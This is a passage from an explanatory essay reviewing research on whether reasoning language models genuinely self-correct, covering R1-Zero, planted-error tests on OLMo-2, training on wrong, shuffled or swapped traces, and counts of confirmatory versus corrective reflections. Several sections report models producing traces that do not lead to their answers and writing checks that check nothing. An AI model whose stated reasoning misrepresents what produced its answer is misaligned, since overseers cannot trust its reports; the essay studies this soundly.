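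The printed examples from V3-Base vary in how much they resemble self-correction. One contains "Aha! I can use this", which introduces a new idea without rejecting an old one. In another, the model finds that an equation gives no valid solution because x can't be 0, which is at least a relevant reason to check for an error, and it suggests doing so.

The third example concerns the number of entries in the first 15 rows of Pascal's triangle. V3-Base begins a calculation, writes "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gives a formula equivalent to n(n + 1)/2. The stage direction probably came from a joke on the web, but the formula is correct and gives 120. An obviously borrowed phrase can still come before a useful restart.

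Base models also differ in the phrases they use. Qwen2.5 models often write "double-check" and "check again", while Llama models tend to write "think again". The DeepSeek models never used "re-evaluate" or "re-examine" in their responses. The researchers suspect that these differences come from each family's training text.

DeepSeek's account of its training data fits this explanation. V3-Base learned from web pages and e-books, and the company says it added no synthetic text. But some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the base model saw a significant volume of reasoning traces. They suggest that these traces let it generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. This is close to what their critics say, but harder to reconcile with another of the company's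 claims, reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), that R1 used trial and error to learn its own strategies for verifying its work.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also offers a partial explanation for the growth in length. GRPO, as first presented, divides the credit or penalty for an attempt by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, though it favours short answers among those that are right.

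The researchers tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO and, separately, with a corrected version that removes this division and another adjustment. Responses grew longer under both methods as the model improved. Under GRPO, they kept growing after improvement slowed. The corrected method largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. Some of the increase in length that looked like a model learning to think for longer may therefore have been a side effect of GRPO's calculations.

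They did not retrain R1-Zero, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The bias favours short right answers, so it can't easily explain why R1-Zero's right answers became eight times as long. A tendency to write at length might have spread from wrong attempts to right ones, or the longer traces might have helped R1-Zero reach right answers.

### Self-correction during pre-training

The January report attributed reflection and similar behaviours to reinforcement learning. Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) quote this claim in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* and test it by looking for self-correction during pre-training, when a model learns only to predict the next token of a large body of text. They mainly studied OLMo-2, an open model with public checkpoints (copies saved during training). They tested 40 checkpoints across three model sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The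 earliest had trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion.

Reflection is rare in ordinary answers, and every model makes different mistakes, so they gave the models mistakes to find. They put a question and a faulty solution in the prompt, added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. They did this for six tasks:

- GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and GSM8K-Platinum, a version with fewer mistakes in the questions and answers
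- two CruxEval tasks, in which the model predicts either the input or the output of a short computer program
- BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 kinds of puzzle
- TriviaQA, where a misleading passage took the place of faulty reasoning

For the word problems, they had another language model turn each correct solution into a short program, change the program in one of seven ways, and turn the result back into prose. The changes included altering a starting quantity, replacing an operation and leaving out a step. They kept only versions that gave a different final answer, which left 8,223 faulty solutions for GSM8K-Platinum alone. In a separate test, they gave the checkpoints their own wrong solutions, using only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly.

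They measured how often a checkpoint reached the right answer and how often its response explicitly acknowledged an error. A language model identified the acknowledgements. On three of the tasks, human annotators agreed with at least 95% of the cases it flagged, but it missed between 24% and 39% of the acknowledgements they found.

At least one recovery occurred in 231 of the 240 combinations of task and checkpoint when the errors were planted, and in 154 when the errors were the models' own. A single recovery is easy to get when a task has hundreds or thousands of questions, so the trends are more informative. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the logarithm of pre-training compute, the amount of computation used to train the checkpoint. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise, and 0 would mean no linear trend.

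| Task | Planted errors: right answer | Planted errors: acknowledges an error | Own errors: right answer | Own errors: acknowledges an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| CruxEval, input | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CruxEval, output | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

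Models acknowledged and corrected planted errors more often with more pre-training. When the errors were their own, acknowledgement increased about as consistently, but correction followed compute much less closely on every task except one. The weaker trend in correction is partly because the questions selected were ones that every checkpoint of a given size had failed. These questions are hard, and a model might recognise that its answer is wrong without being able to find a better one.

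Two responses from the same checkpoint, a 7-billion-parameter model less than a tenth of the way through its pre-training, show the range. In one problem, a man buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays a mechanic $50 an hour for three hours. The planted solution works out $80 for the radiator and $150 for the mechanic, but gives the total as $80. The model continues, "80 is not the answer. What did I do wrong?" It then correctly writes that it left out the mechanic's charge, and fixes that error by adding the two amounts to get $230, the right answer.

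In the other problem, a company has to carry 80 flagstones weighing 75 pounds each in trucks that can each hold 2,000 pounds, and the correct answer is three trucks. The planted solution takes 75 pounds as the total weight and arrives at 0.0375 trucks. The model objects that 0.0375 is not a whole number, rounds it down, and concludes that the company needs 0.037 trucks. Shah and colleagues include this among their examples of explicit reflection. The objection is true and relevant, but the model doesn't act on it and misses the mistake in the total weight.

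### What the word "Wait" contributed

In these experiments it was the researchers who wrote "Wait,". To see how much this mattered, Shah and colleagues also ran GSM8K-Platinum with no added word, and with the fuller admission "Wait, I made a mistake". The checkpoints recovered from some planted errors with no prompting at all, and did so more often as pre-training went on. The full admission helped a great deal. "Wait," alone fell in between, and a simple formula described its effect:

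> accuracy after "Wait," = e × accuracy after the full admission + (1 − e) × accuracy with no added word and no acknowledged error

Here e is the share of responses in which the model acknowledges an error after "Wait,". In an invented example, e is 40% for a checkpoint that solves 50% of problems after the full admission and 10% with no added word. Its accuracy after "Wait," should then be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%, or 26%.

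"Wait," seems to help mainly by getting the model to write that something is wrong. Once it has, it does about as well as when the prompt tells it there is an error. This is evidence that acknowledging an error affects what the model does next. It is much weaker evidence about why a model would begin to doubt a step, since the researchers introduced the doubt themselves.

On their own, the checkpoints tended to follow the faulty reasoning. Shah and colleagues compared the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to two endings for a planted solution: the wrong answer that followed from it and the correct answer that contradicted it. No checkpoint favoured the correct answer on average, although the gap narrowed with pre-training and almost closed for some of the largest ones.

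The study also lacks a matching set of sound solutions followed by "Wait,", which the discrimination measure requires. Every faulty solution led to a wrong answer. A model could score well on acknowledgement by writing "that is not the answer" after every "Wait,". Accuracy is better evidence because the model has to find the right answer. But it could do that by solving the problem again from the beginning, without noticing what was wrong with the solution it had read. Shah and colleagues count any correct answer as reflection, even if the model never mentions an error, so their figures don't exclude this possibility.

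### What the origin of a habit can prove

These studies weaken the argument that R1-Zero had nobody to imitate, but they don't show that it was only imitating. Children learn to say "hang on, that can't be right" from adults, and can still come to say it because something isn't right. Similarly, reward could have changed what triggers such a phrase in R1-Zero, even if the phrase itself came from elsewhere.

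Reinforcement learning needs some such starting point, because it can't strengthen a behaviour that never occurs in any attempt. If V3-Base sometimes wrote "Wait", it will sometimes have written it after an error and then reached the right answer, and at other times written it in the middle of a sound solution. Training might have strengthened the useful cases more than the others, or it might have made the word more common everywhere.

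"Reflection emerged through reinforcement learning" could therefore mean that training created self-correction, that it made self-correction more frequent, or that it made it better timed. Frequency and timing can come apart completely. Suppose a base model writes 1,000 steps, of which 100 are faulty, and training then changes its habits in one of two ways:

| Invented model | Faulty steps revised | Sound steps revised | All revisions |
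|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 20 |
| After training, more frequent but no better timed | 14 of 100 | 126 of 900 | 140 |
| After training, better timed but no more frequent | 11 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 20 |

Counting revisions would show a sevenfold increase in the model whose timing hadn't improved, and no change in the one that had learned to time its revisions better. DeepSeek's word counts therefore could not show whether a model had become more responsive to reasons or just wrote more.

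Reward did not create short self-corrections or their wording. V3-Base wrote them before its reasoning training, and OLMo-2 could recover from planted errors without any reinforcement learning. Reward may still have created more extended forms of self-correction, such as abandoning and resuming several approaches over thousands of tokens. The base model's responses were usually too short to contain these.

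There is good evidence that training made reflection more frequent per response. Counts of reflective words rose during training, and R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base on the same problems. For the reasons given above, it is uncertain whether reflection also became more frequent relative to response length.

There is little evidence on whether R1-Zero corrects itself at the right moments. Its higher scores could come from better-placed corrections, but also from better first attempts or more attempts within each trace. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports on 100 responses sampled for each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. On nearly half of these questions, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. The timing could still have been good, because a model that reflects only when an attempt is going badly would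 reflect most in its worst attempts. Its reflective responses could then be less accurate even if every correction helped.

R1-Zero's reward also gave it little reason to be selective about what it rechecked. Missing an error could lose it the reward for a right answer, while rechecking a sound step didn't affect the reward as long as the answer stayed the same and the trace stayed within the length limit. We should expect this kind of training to produce a model that checks too much. DeepSeek's researchers say that R1, the finished model, still reasons excessively on some simple questions.

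A direct test would compare the discrimination scores of V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same steps, without adding "Wait,". If training with reward had improved the timing of self-correction, R1-Zero would score higher.

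## Training on wrong or scrambled solutions

Training a model on wrong or scrambled solutions is another way to test what it learns when it learns to correct itself. These solutions are poor examples of what counts as an error and how to fix it, so a model should learn self-correction badly from them if self-correction depends on reasons. If the model learns just as well from them, it may only be picking up how corrections sound.

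In three experiments from 2025, models learned surprisingly well from faulty solutions, but the faults were very different. A solution can reach a wrong answer through mostly sound checks, contain a correction that comes before the mistake, or belong to another problem.

### Wrong answers in a number game

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines why some models gain much more than others from the same reinforcement learning. It uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

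They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a small bonus for the right format. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues then had a language model count four behaviours in the responses:

- verification, or checking a result against what the problem requires
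- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into smaller ones
- backward chaining, or working back from the target, for instance by looking for a factor of 75 in order to reach 75

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that used particular behaviours, then primed Llama by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of them before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Priming with empty traces, or with placeholder tokens filling the same length, left it at about 30–35%, so longer responses alone didn't help.

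Claude got some of the games wrong, and Gandhi and colleagues made a priming set entirely from wrong solutions that still contained the four behaviours. Llama did as well after training on this set as after training on one with correct solutions. They conclude that the behaviours matter more than the correctness of the answers.

This sounds like strong evidence that Llama learned a style. But a wrong solution can get a good deal right, as in this invented trace for the game above:

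> 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43, which is too high. 30 − 25 + 3 × 4 = 17, which is too low. (30 + 25 − 3) ÷ 4 = 13, still too low. Try (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 = 32. That works.

The last sum comes to 23, so the answer is wrong. The three rejections before it are correct, and each includes a good reason. Most attempts at a Countdown game fail, so even an unsuccessful search can contain many sums rejected for missing the target. Gandhi and colleagues selected the wrong solutions by their final answers, not by whether each rejection was justified. A harder test would be to prime Llama with traces that reject sums for no reason, or reject sums that reach the target.

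*Shape of Thought* (2025) describes a similar result without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces improved mathematical reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct solutions written by people, even when the traces ended in wrong answers. Here too the wrong traces may have contained many sound steps. The two sets of solutions also differ in who wrote them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of correctness.

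In the Countdown experiment, reinforcement learning may also have repaired some of the damage, since both versions of Llama went through it after priming. When the priming set contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more frequent and the other two rarer, though the higher counts don't show that the model was using them at better moments. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) recommends checking whether a behaviour is associated with correct answers before rewarding it.

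The way Qwen changed during training is better evidence of responsiveness. Early on, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found one that worked. To do this reliably, it must have been sensitive to whether a combination reached the target. A keyword count would have recorded the change as a loss of self-correction.

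### Altered digits and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which hardly ever writes reflective phrases, on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with several versions of the traces, each damaged in a different way. They used no reinforcement learning afterwards, so it couldn't have made up for the damage. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems and the change from the model's 56.7% accuracy before fine-tuning.

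| Training traces | Average accuracy | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 66.3% | +9.6 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | +6.4 |
| Half of digits randomised | 64.2% | +7.5 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% | +5.3 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7% | −54.0 |
| All reflection keywords removed | 63.0% | +6.3 |
| A third of steps shuffled | 62.3% | +5.6 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | −0.6 |
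| All steps deleted, leaving the written-up solution | 49.5% | −7.2 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% | −12.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace is critical and the content of its steps has little effect. In their most striking result, the model kept more than half of the improvement when 70% of the digits in its training traces were randomised. This could turn a correction such as "3 × 18 is 54, not 44" into "7 × 12 is 94, not 41", which still sounds like a correction but no longer contains a reason.

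"Little effect" is too strong, though, because the correct traces added only 9.6 points, and training on wrong answers lost 3.2 of them, a third of the benefit. Removing every reflection keyword lowered the score by about as much. Small differences between the rows mean little, since one of the four tests has only 30 problems, and a single problem on it moves the average by 0.8 points. Removing a fifth of the keywords appeared to do more harm than removing them all.

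Accuracy collapsed when every digit was random, so content matters a great deal at some point. The share of digits that remain correct may explain why the collapse was so sudden. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, about 37% are still right, because a random digit sometimes matches the original. Each of the nine wrong digits appears in a given place only about 7% of the time, so the right digit is still the model's best prediction wherever it can work it out. Once all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely and the training teaches the model to write nonsense. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is correct, the model tolerated bad arithmetic because it could already do arithmetic and the training hadn't yet overridden that ability.

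In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers did the opposite, removing every token except numbers and symbols from traces for tasks such as long multiplication. This made little difference to accuracy. They conclude that the main function of these traces is to store intermediate results. Together with the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that models need the numbers in a trace more than the words.

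The shuffled traces are the most informative about self-correction. Li and colleagues had a language model divide each trace into steps, starting a new one at each backtrack, check or other change of direction, and then shuffled the steps. Each step was still sensible mathematics about the right problem, but a correction could now come before the error it corrected.

The model trained on these traces wrote more reflective phrases than the model trained on the originals, averaging 70 per response instead of 32 on one set of problems. More than 92% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it hadn't made. Its accuracy was no better than before fine-tuning.

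This looks like a learned style without responsiveness, and it differs clearly from what the model learned from traces in their original order. "Structure" in these experiments therefore includes both form and the relation between a correction and the text it corrects, which a model needs to respond to reasons at all. The model could still have learned this relation superficially, for example by writing "Wait" after any long calculation. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and counted keywords, but didn't compare how often the models revised faulty steps with how often they revised sound ones.

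The amount of damage also affects the comparison. Shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as giving every trace a wrong answer. The contrast between structure and content appears only when most of the steps are out of place. Deleting steps has the further drawback of shortening the traces. When all the steps were deleted, the model's responses to the same problems fell from about 3,550 tokens to 480. Shuffling avoids this problem because it made responses longer.

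### Search traces from the wrong maze

It is often unclear whether a step in an ordinary mathematical trace is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training models on a formal search procedure that a program could check line by line. One of them, Kambhampati, argues more generally in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) against calling traces reasoning.

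The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Their training traces recorded the steps of A*, a standard search method that gives each cell a score:

> f = g + h

Here g is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h is the distance from the cell to the goal, ignoring walls. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds its free neighbours to a list of cells to consider. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the start has g = 0 and h = 3. A free neighbour at (1, 4) has g = 1 and h = 2, and the trace records it as "create 1 4 c1 c2". When walls make one route look longer, the search returns to a cell on another route. This is a kind of backtracking, but the search doesn't label any step a mistake.

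Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, using 500,000 mazes at a time. Some models learned from the correct trace for each maze. Others learned from swapped traces, in which each maze came with the trace from an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for its own. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new mazes of the same kind:

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
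|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

The models with swapped traces found correct paths more often, although none of the traces they produced was valid and most described a search through some other maze. Repeating the cave-like experiment from a different random starting point gave a similar gap, 64.9% versus 86.8%.

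The experiment shows that a model can produce a plausible trace and then a correct answer without the trace having led to the answer. A swapped trace contains no information about the right path, so the model had to learn to find the path from the maze itself. Changing the content of its traces would probably have had almost no effect on its answers.

The reason irrelevant traces helped so much is less clear. They may have taught the models general facts about grids, or given them more computation before answering. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable trace. But placeholder tokens didn't help Llama with Countdown, so extra computation can't explain every case. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that a trace's tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that their role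 in the computation need not match their meaning in English.

These results leave open whether models use correct traces. In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues varied the proportion of swapped traces in the training data. Accuracy fell when they swapped a small share, then rose again as they approached a full swap. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. But the initial fall suggests that models trained on mostly correct traces did rely on their content, since swapping a few should otherwise have done little harm. Models trained only on swapped traces seem to have learned to solve the problems without relying on that content.

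The standard of validity is also strict, since one wrong operation makes a whole trace invalid and a trace can run to thousands of tokens. Some of the invalid traces from the models trained on correct traces may therefore have been nearly right. In about 8% of all responses from the model for mazes without loops, the trace followed every rule of the search, but the model then gave a different path from the one it had found. This is more direct evidence that an answer can fail to follow from its trace.

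### Small models and pretrained ones

The maze models started with random parameters and were trained only on mazes. A large pretrained model has been trained on many explanations in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so it might use a trace differently. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes without loops, with the search traces written in English.

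| Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Another kind without loops, with long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves carved by a random walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The main result, that irrelevant traces are as good as correct ones and much better than none, didn't carry over to Qwen3-8B. On four of the five kinds of maze tested, swapped traces gave worse results than no traces. Correct traces helped a good deal on the mazes with long corridors but did harm in the caves. The researchers consider these results largely consistent with their main findings, partly because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than Qwen3-8B had before fine-tuning. But the model trained only on the paths improved just as much.

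Li and colleagues' experiment points in the same direction. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 12.2 points lower than before when they trained it on traces whose steps had all been replaced with steps from other problems, their closest equivalent to swapped traces. The comparison is inexact because a swapped maze trace is still coherent from beginning to end. But Valmeekam and colleagues also cite work on question answering in which pretrained models did show a similar disconnect between traces and answers. The evidence on pretrained models is therefore mixed, and the maze results alone can't establish how such models use their traces.

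### Whether reward can repair a faulty start

Even if a model first learns only the form of self-correction, reward might later train it to use that form to correct real errors, as may have happened with R1-Zero. A model that has learned to write "Wait, let me check" at least has a place in its trace where checking could happen.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found some evidence that reward can make up for bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on solutions to school word problems that contained planted mistakes, such as a wrong operation or a missing step. They varied the type, position and number of mistakes across 361 versions of the training data. After fine-tuning on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts. When every solution was corrupted, the average fell to 13.8%.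 Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60% in both cases.

The model did even better after fine-tuning on eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. It reached 69.3%, compared with 35.0% after reinforcement learning alone. Misra and colleagues infer that fine-tuning teaches form and reward teaches function. However, some of that form was only the layout of an answer. Their marking program accepted answers only in an exact format, and the model without fine-tuning often produced badly formatted traces. Given 32 attempts at each problem, that model solved 80.1%, and the other models' lead shrank to less than 10 points.

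They also scored only the answers, so the recovery doesn't show that the written steps became correct. In the maze experiments, where a program could check the steps, reinforcement learning improved the answers without making the traces more valid. The model trained on swapped traces from cave-like mazes rose from 89.1% to 98.5% correct paths but still produced no valid traces. The model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% correct paths, while the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, almost all traces from the model trained on correct traces remained valid.

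Reward doesn't guarantee useful self-correction either, even though a well-timed correction can rescue an answer and so earn a reward. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and had learned through reinforcement learning to write passages that backtrack or check their work. These passages brought no measurable gain in accuracy. One of the models, VLAA-Thinker-3B, got 44.2% of geometry problems right when it answered once. When it generated four answers and chose the best one itself, it got 27.5% right, whereas taking the most common answer gave 46.4%. This model had learned to write checks without becoming reliable at judging its own work, though choosing between finished answers isn't the same as correcting a step, and reading a diagram adds its own difficulties.

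Developers can also train a model on examples in which the corrections follow real errors. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses a program that checks the task to identify failed branches, then turns these branches into examples of recovery.

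## How often reconsidering changes an answer for the better

If models correct themselves for good reasons, reconsidering should usually improve their answers. Researchers can check this in a trained model by comparing its answers before and after it reconsiders, or by comparing traces where it changes course with traces where it doesn't. Both comparisons have produced discouraging figures, though some are weaker evidence than they seem.

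### First answers and final answers

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after they reconsidered. The study collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. The easiest set was MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and the hardest were the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Another language model marked every line of each trace that contained a candidate answer, meaning a value that answers the question directly or after one trivial step.

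Kang and colleagues treat the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. They call it confirmatory if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays the same, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. The remaining reflections change a wrong answer to a different wrong answer or a right answer to a wrong one.

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%. Averaged over the five sets, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers. Magistral-Small, from the French company Mistral, for example, wrote an average of about 9,500 tokens before its first answer and 6,500 after it, and its final answers were 3 points more accurate than its first.

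The counting rule accounts for some of the 90%. The instructions required marking a candidate answer every time it appeared, even if the trace was only restating it. If a model writes "so m + n = 38" and then "the answer is 38" on the next line, the second line counts as a confirmatory reflection even though the model hasn't checked anything.

Restated answers may also help explain why the models appeared to reflect more on easy problems than on hard ones. Magistral-Small averaged 9.3 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 but only 3.9 on the 2024 AIME. Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. But a model might also do most of its checking on a hard problem before it states any answer, which their method would miss.

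### What a check should change

The 90% figure has a more basic problem, because a check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right on its first answer, and reflects five times on each. A perfect checker would fix all 20 wrong answers at the first reflection and change nothing else. Only 20 of its 500 reflections would be corrective, and the other 480, or 96%, would be confirmatory. For a model that always kept its first answer, the confirmatory share would be 100%. We should therefore expect a high share of confirmatory reflections from an excellent checker as well as from a useless one.

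The two differ in what their checks would have done if the answer had been wrong. The gain in accuracy gives a rough idea of this:

> net repair = (final accuracy − first accuracy) ÷ (100% − first accuracy)

If 80% of first answers are right and reflection adds 2 points, errors per 100 problems fall from 20 to 18, a net reduction of one in ten. The model may have corrected 2 wrong answers and kept all the right ones, or it may have corrected 8 and changed 6 right answers to wrong ones. In the second case, it corrected 40% of its wrong answers and lost 7.5% of its right ones, so it was much more sensitive to error than the 2-point gain suggests.

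The table applies the formula to the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B. AMC is an easier American competition, and OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad problems.

| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% |
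| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

For the other seven models, the average accuracies give a net repair of between 7% and 17%, but the results vary widely by benchmark. Qwen3-8B seems to repair two thirds of its errors on MATH-500 and almost none on the 2024 AIME. The much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528 has nearly the same pattern, at 67% and 4%.

Difficulty probably explains much of the contrast. A model may notice an error without being able to fix it, as with the OLMo-2 checkpoints and their own wrong solutions. A low repair rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect its errors.

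The MATH-500 figure may also be too high. Human annotators accepted 94% of a sample of 426 extracted answers, so the extracting model made a mistake on about 1 in 17. Only about 1 in 13 of Qwen3-8B's first answers on MATH-500 was wrong, so a fair number of its apparent corrections could be cases where the extracting model mistook an intermediate value for an answer.

Kang and colleagues also tried removing the reflections. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers and stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced one. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points. The drop is close to the 3.5 points Qwen3-8B had gained between its first and final answers, so most of that gain was probably real. On MATH-500, though, the interrupted model still got 94.4% right, compared with 92.2% for its recorded first answers. This fits the suspicion that some of the recorded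 first answers weren't really the model's answers.

None of this shows directly what a particular check would have done with an error, which is a matter for experiments with planted errors.

### Learning from traces with more reflection

Kang and colleagues tested whether reflection might still be useful as training material. They took traces by Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace at its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the original model write up the solution from there. They trimmed the six training sets to 28 million tokens each, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer problems. Then they fine-tuned two ordinary language models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each set.

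Models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces cut at the sixth answer were, on average, 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on traces cut at the first. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1's traces, later corrections accounted for more of the gain, at 1.15 points compared with 2.65 from first answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that training on reflections helps because the model sees several ways of solving the same problem.

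These traces were poor examples of correction because the selection favoured ones that kept repeating a right answer. A second experiment addressed this objection using about 6,000 problems, each with two successful traces by Qwen3-8B. One trace contained at least one corrective reflection, and the other only confirmed a right answer. The researchers varied the share of problems for which they trained on the corrective trace, from none to all.

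Training on thousands of successful corrections made no clear difference to how often the models corrected their own wrong answers. When Llama had just given a wrong answer, its next candidate answer was right 5.0% of the time after training with no corrective traces and 5.3% after training only on corrective traces. For Qwen, the figures were 4.1% and 3.6%. This fits the reading that self-correction is a learned style, although learning to repair an error may also depend on mathematical ability that fine-tuning on 6,000 problems can't supply.

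Kang and colleagues found a similar effect from reinforcement learning when they compared two published models with their versions before that training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter one, while reflection added only 0.1 and 0.3 points to the improvement, respectively. These results suggest that reinforcement learning makes models better at reaching a first answer but does very little to make them better at correcting it.

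However, a model can correct itself before it gives its first answer. Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,900 tokens on average before its first candidate answer, and any slip it caught in that text counts towards that answer's accuracy. In the pencil trace, for example, the model replaces 44 before it says how many pencils are left. If training made such corrections more frequent or better timed, first answers would become more accurate, as they did in these experiments. The experiments don't show whether the models made fewer slips or caught more of them.

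### Traces in which the model changes course

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of course anywhere in a trace. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on each of three tasks: mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to let one car out. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. Each checkpoint then made eight attempts at every test problem at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into picking each token. This produced 723,200 traces.

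A trace counts as having a shift if it contains a cue such as "wait" or "scratch that" and GPT-4o judges that the model then materially revised its plan. The instructions for human annotators, whose labels were used to check GPT-4o's, excluded minor arithmetic fixes, so the category is closer to backtracking than to repairing a single step.

From shifts, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro build a formal definition of an "aha" event. It applies to a problem q and a checkpoint k, and has three conditions:

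1. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of attempts that solved q was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of attempts at q that contained a shift was below δ₂.
3. At checkpoint k, attempts with a shift are more accurate than attempts overall, by a margin greater than δ₃:

> accuracy on q at k, given a shift − accuracy on q at k > δ₃

All three thresholds were usually 1/8. With eight attempts per problem, one trace can be enough to meet the third condition. In one published example, the model must find the minimum of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. It first gets infinity, writes that this isn't a finite minimum, then switches to a standard inequality and gets the correct answer, 64. The other seven attempts had no shift and failed, so the margin is 100% − 12.5%, or 87.5 percentage points.

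The objection in that trace is a good reason to start again. Another example is less reassuring, because either the scoring or the printed example must be wrong. The problem asks for a sum of absolute values of whole numbers, and the only trace with a shift is scored as correct, but its printed answer is −1/27.

Aha events were rare, occurring in 1.79% of samples pooled across every task, checkpoint and temperature. We can infer little from this rate about how well the model corrects itself, because the second condition requires a problem on which the model had hardly ever changed course before. A model that had made sensible corrections on every problem from the beginning would never have an aha event, even though responsiveness to reasons doesn't have to begin suddenly.

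### Why the pooled gap misleads

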